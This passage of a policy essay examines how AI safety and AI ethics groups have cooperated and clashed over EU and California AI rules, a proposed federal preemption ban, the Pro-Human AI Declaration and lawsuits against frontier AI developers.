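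AI Now and Gebru's institute, DAIR, led a larger effort in April 2023, about two weeks after Gebru and her co-authors attacked the pause letter. The European Commission's draft Act put most of its duties on high-risk uses, so the developer of a model with no fixed use could escape them. National governments had proposed covering these developers but exempting any whose instructions excluded high-risk uses. Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023), in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*, called this exemption a dangerous loophole. They argued that a company buying a model usually can't inspect its training data, so it can't remove the prejudices the developer built in.

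The Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* had 57 signatories. Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor signed it, as did Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, six people from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Michael Aird of Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism. Häggström also signed, along with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Cave, Belfield and McInerney, the Cambridge researchers who had already worked across the two fields.

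However, the safety researchers signed only as individuals, and none of the nine institutions that signed was an AI safety organisation. The brief is therefore evidence that some people in AI safety would follow AI Now's lead, but not that their employers would. Sarah Myers West of AI Now told Tech Policy Press that discussions had begun before the launch of ChatGPT (*Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*), so the brief was not a response to the later quarrel over the pause letter.

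The brief also worked because it left out a disputed issue. Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) pointed out that the brief made no separate recommendations on open-source AI, which developers release for others to use and modify. Mozilla, one of the signatories, wanted the Act to account for the "special nature of open source" (*How the EU can take on general purpose AI*). The Future of Life Institute wanted the Act to cover open-source systems (Brakel and Uuk, 2023, *FLI Position Paper*). Legislators still had to decide the question, and the final Act exempts open models from some of the paperwork unless they pose what it calls systemic risk.

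The Act does put duties on developers of general-purpose models, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. It is hard to say how much the brief contributed, because ChatGPT had made an exemption for such models difficult to defend regardless of who was lobbying.

### Two California bills

In California, AI safety groups took the lead on SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic dangers. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. According to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, an EA Forum post that quotes the sponsors, supporters included Hinton, Bengio, more than 120 employees of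 leading AI companies, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, several other large unions and the National Organization for Women.

AI Now and DAIR were not among the sponsors, and the bill offered little to researchers who study discrimination. It applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and it addressed harms on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. It would not have helped a tenant rejected by a biased screening program. This probably explains much of the distance between the bill and AI ethics researchers, although that is an inference from the bill's text, not a reason the two institutes gave.

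Groups concerned with technology's present harms were divided. Kaili Lambe of Accountable Tech regretted the veto of SB 1047. She told The Hill, in *The future of AI rules*, that the bill had put safeguards on "some of the biggest and scariest unknown potential uses of AI". Rob Eleveld of the Transparency Coalition thought lobbyists had already weakened the bill too much. In *California SB 1047 watchdog or lapdog*, he also supported AB 2013, which required developers to disclose information about their training data. Newsom signed AB 2013 the day before he vetoed SB 1047.

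The bill's opponents also had a broad coalition, so a coalition's breadth is weak evidence that its bill is a good one. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, reported that AI researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California had written against the bill. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), whose signatories said they came from across the ideological spectrum, objected that the bill regulated the development of models.

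Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It makes large developers publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). AI ethics researchers have long asked companies for more disclosure, so the two groups agreed on the method. But SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, so a developer doesn't have to report that its model treats job applicants unfairly. Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, this time with the Secure AI Project, a safety group.

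While California was still debating SB 1047, Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, had listed measures that both camps could support for their own reasons:

- more AI expertise in government
- better ways of measuring what AI systems can do
- independent audits
- a public system for tracking incidents
- disclosure of training data and test results
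- clear liability for harm

Some observers warned that the feud between effective altruists and AI ethics researchers was helping technology lobbyists, who opposed regulation of both present harms and catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 includes some measures that both camps could support, but applies them only to the catastrophic risks that concern effective altruists. An incident database could serve both camps equally well if legislators defined "incident" to include both wrongful arrests and AI models escaping their developers' control.

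### The vote against a federal ban

The most successful alliance only had to block a proposal. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have prevented states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. This threatened both laws against algorithmic discrimination and bills like SB 53, so both camps had reason to oppose it.

On 25 June more than a hundred organisations asked the Senate to reject the ban, in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). DAIR (Gebru's institute), Data & Society and Mozilla signed it alongside Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for rules on emerging technologies. The letter was mainly about civil rights and consumer protection, and mostly described present harms, such as sexual conversations between chatbots and children, biased medical decisions and deepfakes.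 But it also warned of catastrophic misuse, in which AI might help people attack critical infrastructure or make biological weapons. The signatories said they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the budget bill, but were united on this one.

Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz then negotiated a compromise, but it collapsed within a day. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) reports that early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment, co-sponsored by Blackburn, to remove the ban. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* adds that Cruz voted to remove it and that only Thom Tillis voted to keep it.

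Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America credited the Senate's removal of the moratorium on state AI regulation to pressure from groups as different as the Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals (The Markup, *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill*, 2025). He had signed the European brief two years earlier, when he worked at EPIC, a privacy organisation. ARI says it helped organise more than 130 groups and 260 state legislators (MacKenzie, in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*). The Future of Life Institute and Data & Society joined ARI's coalition.

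These claims come from people who campaigned against the ban, and the cooperation between AI safety and AI ethics was a small part of a much larger opposition. Republican governors and state attorneys general also opposed the ban, and probably mattered more to Republican senators than DAIR did. The margin also makes the opposition look stronger than it was. The ban still seemed likely to survive hours before the vote, and once it was clearly going to fail, senators had little reason to defend it.

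The alliance continued after the vote. More than 250 organisations opposed adding a ban to a defence bill in November 2025 (Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025)), and more than 130 opposed another federal bill the following June (Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026)). The alliance also faced the kind of test that Stix and Maas had in mind. Such a coalition could be split by offering some members something they badly want in return for their support, and many people in AI safety want protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. In December 2025 a whistleblower coalition rejected such a deal in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025). Its members supported a federal whistleblower law, but argued that it would be much less useful if Congress abolished the state laws whose violations employees might report.

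### From superintelligence to "pro-human" AI

Agreeing on what should happen is harder than opposing a ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and strong public support for it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

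The statement had wide political support but was poorly suited to bringing the two research communities together. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a myth could support a ban, since they would lose nothing from it. But signing would suggest that companies might soon build superintelligence, and critics such as Gebru consider that suggestion harmful in itself.

For its next, much broader campaign, the institute brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans in early January 2026, including progressive organisers, union representatives, religious leaders, Trump supporters and AI safety advocates. They did not know beforehand who else would be there. The event's organisers deliberately left out the AI industry, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which summarises a report in The Verge.

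The result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, was published in March 2026. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reports that the declaration has 34 principles, including mandatory labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. The organisations that signed include PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaign against the development of superintelligence; the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labour organisation; Public Citizen, a consumer group; and Tegmark's institute. Individual signatories include Bannon, Bengio and Stuart Russell.

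Meredith Whittaker, the closest to AI ethics of the people Dawn names, also signed the declaration. Her signature is notable because the declaration repeats the demand to halt work on superintelligence, as The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports. She can support that demand without believing that AI threatens human extinction, since a halt would also restrain the companies whose concentrated power she has criticised for years.

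Stix and Maas's warning about vague wording applies only partly to the declaration. A legislator could draft a labelling law from it almost at once, but "AI must serve humanity" could mean nearly anything. It is also unclear which of the 34 principles a given signatory would spend time on. More than 50 organisations have since formed the Pro-Human AI Coalition, co-founded by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, to coordinate policy and test messages. The coalition could turn some of the principles into bills, and its members would then find out how far they agree.

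### Suing the companies over their own warnings

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them developing more advanced models. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen; the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; the Irreplaceable Education Fund; and the Alliance for Secure AI, which warns about losing control of advanced AI. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, and Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that they also argue the companies are creating a public nuisance.

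Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* lists Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25% chance of disaster. Lazar and his colleagues argued in 2023 that executives who believed such things should shut down their data centres, and the plaintiffs are in effect asking a judge to make the executives act on their stated beliefs.

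Public Citizen's position had changed considerably in a year. At a congressional hearing in December 2025, its witness said the harms of AI were "no longer speculative" and listed deepfakes, discrimination, workplace surveillance and fraud (Branch, 2025, *Enabling 21st Century AI*). In 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and others warned of widespread AI-enabled cyberattacks, the group accused them of hypocrisy for fighting safeguards at the same time (Public Citizen, *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*). The two positions are consistent, because accusing companies of hypocrisy about a danger does not deny that the danger is real.

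Because the complaint quotes executives' own warnings, a skeptic can join the case without making a forecast. The companies are either knowingly taking an enormous risk or have misled the public, depending on whether the warnings are sincere. But the plaintiffs also allege that increasingly autonomous systems could lead to a permanent loss of control, and cite cyberattacks that AI systems have already carried out, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Anyone who considers loss of control a fantasy would find it hard to sign this part of the complaint.

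A month earlier, eight states had combined the two sets of concerns in lawsuits against OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT coached teenagers and others to harm themselves or other people, and also want to stop the company from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. State prosecutors don't belong to either research community, which may make it easier for them to borrow from both.

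### The case against joining forces

AI ethics groups risk lending credibility to a story they believe is false. If talk of extinction mainly serves the companies, a consumer group that repeats Amodei's 25% estimate in court is advertising how powerful his product is. This risk may depend more on who drafts a text than on who signs it. The AI Now brief avoided the problem because its writers described only harms they recognised. A critic who joined the Pro-Human campaign had much less control over the message, because the institute behind the pause letter helped to coordinate the declaration and paid $8 million for a related series of advertisements.

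AI safety groups worry instead that their allies will tie them to a political party. Arnold and Toner observe that the harms AI ethics researchers emphasise, to workers, minorities and the environment, echo the concerns of the contemporary left. Many people in AI safety have more in common with libertarians or national security hawks. A safety group that wants Republican votes therefore takes a risk by joining a civil rights campaign, especially since the Trump administration already attacks effective altruists. The Future of Life Institute responded by recruiting prominent conservatives. That helps in a Republican Congress, but it makes the alliance harder for AI ethics researchers, because someone who studies racial discrimination may well refuse to share a platform with Bannon.

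The two camps disagree about some measures. Many AI safety researchers fear that nobody can recall a dangerous model once its developer has released the weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Many AI ethics researchers value open models because outsiders can study them without a company's permission. Licensing causes a similar conflict because it can keep out reckless developers but can also protect the large companies already in the market. None of the measures on Arnold and Toner's list concerns open weights or licences, which is probably one reason the list seems easy for both camps to support.

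Opponents of SB 1047 often called it an attempt by the big AI companies to capture their regulators. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, written from the safety side, replies that OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed the bill. That is a good answer to the charge that they were behind it, but it doesn't show that the bill wouldn't have hurt smaller competitors, because a company can dislike a rule and still benefit if the rule hurts its rivals more.

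### How allies speak of each other

Sunstein thought that agreements like this let people with different beliefs show each other respect. The people who signed the AI Now brief are a rough test of this, because many of them have since written or spoken about the other camp.

Hendrycks's organisation published the extinction statement within seven weeks of his signing the brief. Amba Kak, one of the brief's main authors, then criticised industry leaders' letters in Nature, and in 2024 Häggström accused Gebru of misleadingly cutting a quotation from Hinton. Gebru still treats warnings about existential risk as a sales pitch, three and a half years after she and Hendrycks signed the brief and more than a year after DAIR joined Encode in opposing the federal ban. These are only a few prominent people, and they might have been harsher without the joint work, but their criticism has not obviously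 softened.

That isn't surprising, since an organiser circulates the letter and two signatories may never exchange a word. The New Orleans meeting gave people more chance to talk. Joe Allen, a co-founder of the campaign group Humans First who used to work on Bannon's programme *War Room*, said that the range of people there surprised him at first, but that they quickly agreed on their main safety concerns. He comes from the populist right, though, so his surprise is better evidence about American party politics than about AI safety and AI ethics.

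Whittaker and Tegmark are a more relevant pair. They were friendly in Davos about six weeks before the declaration bearing both their names appeared. But they may already have been working together on Signal's code by then, so the campaign could as easily be a result of their good relations as a cause.
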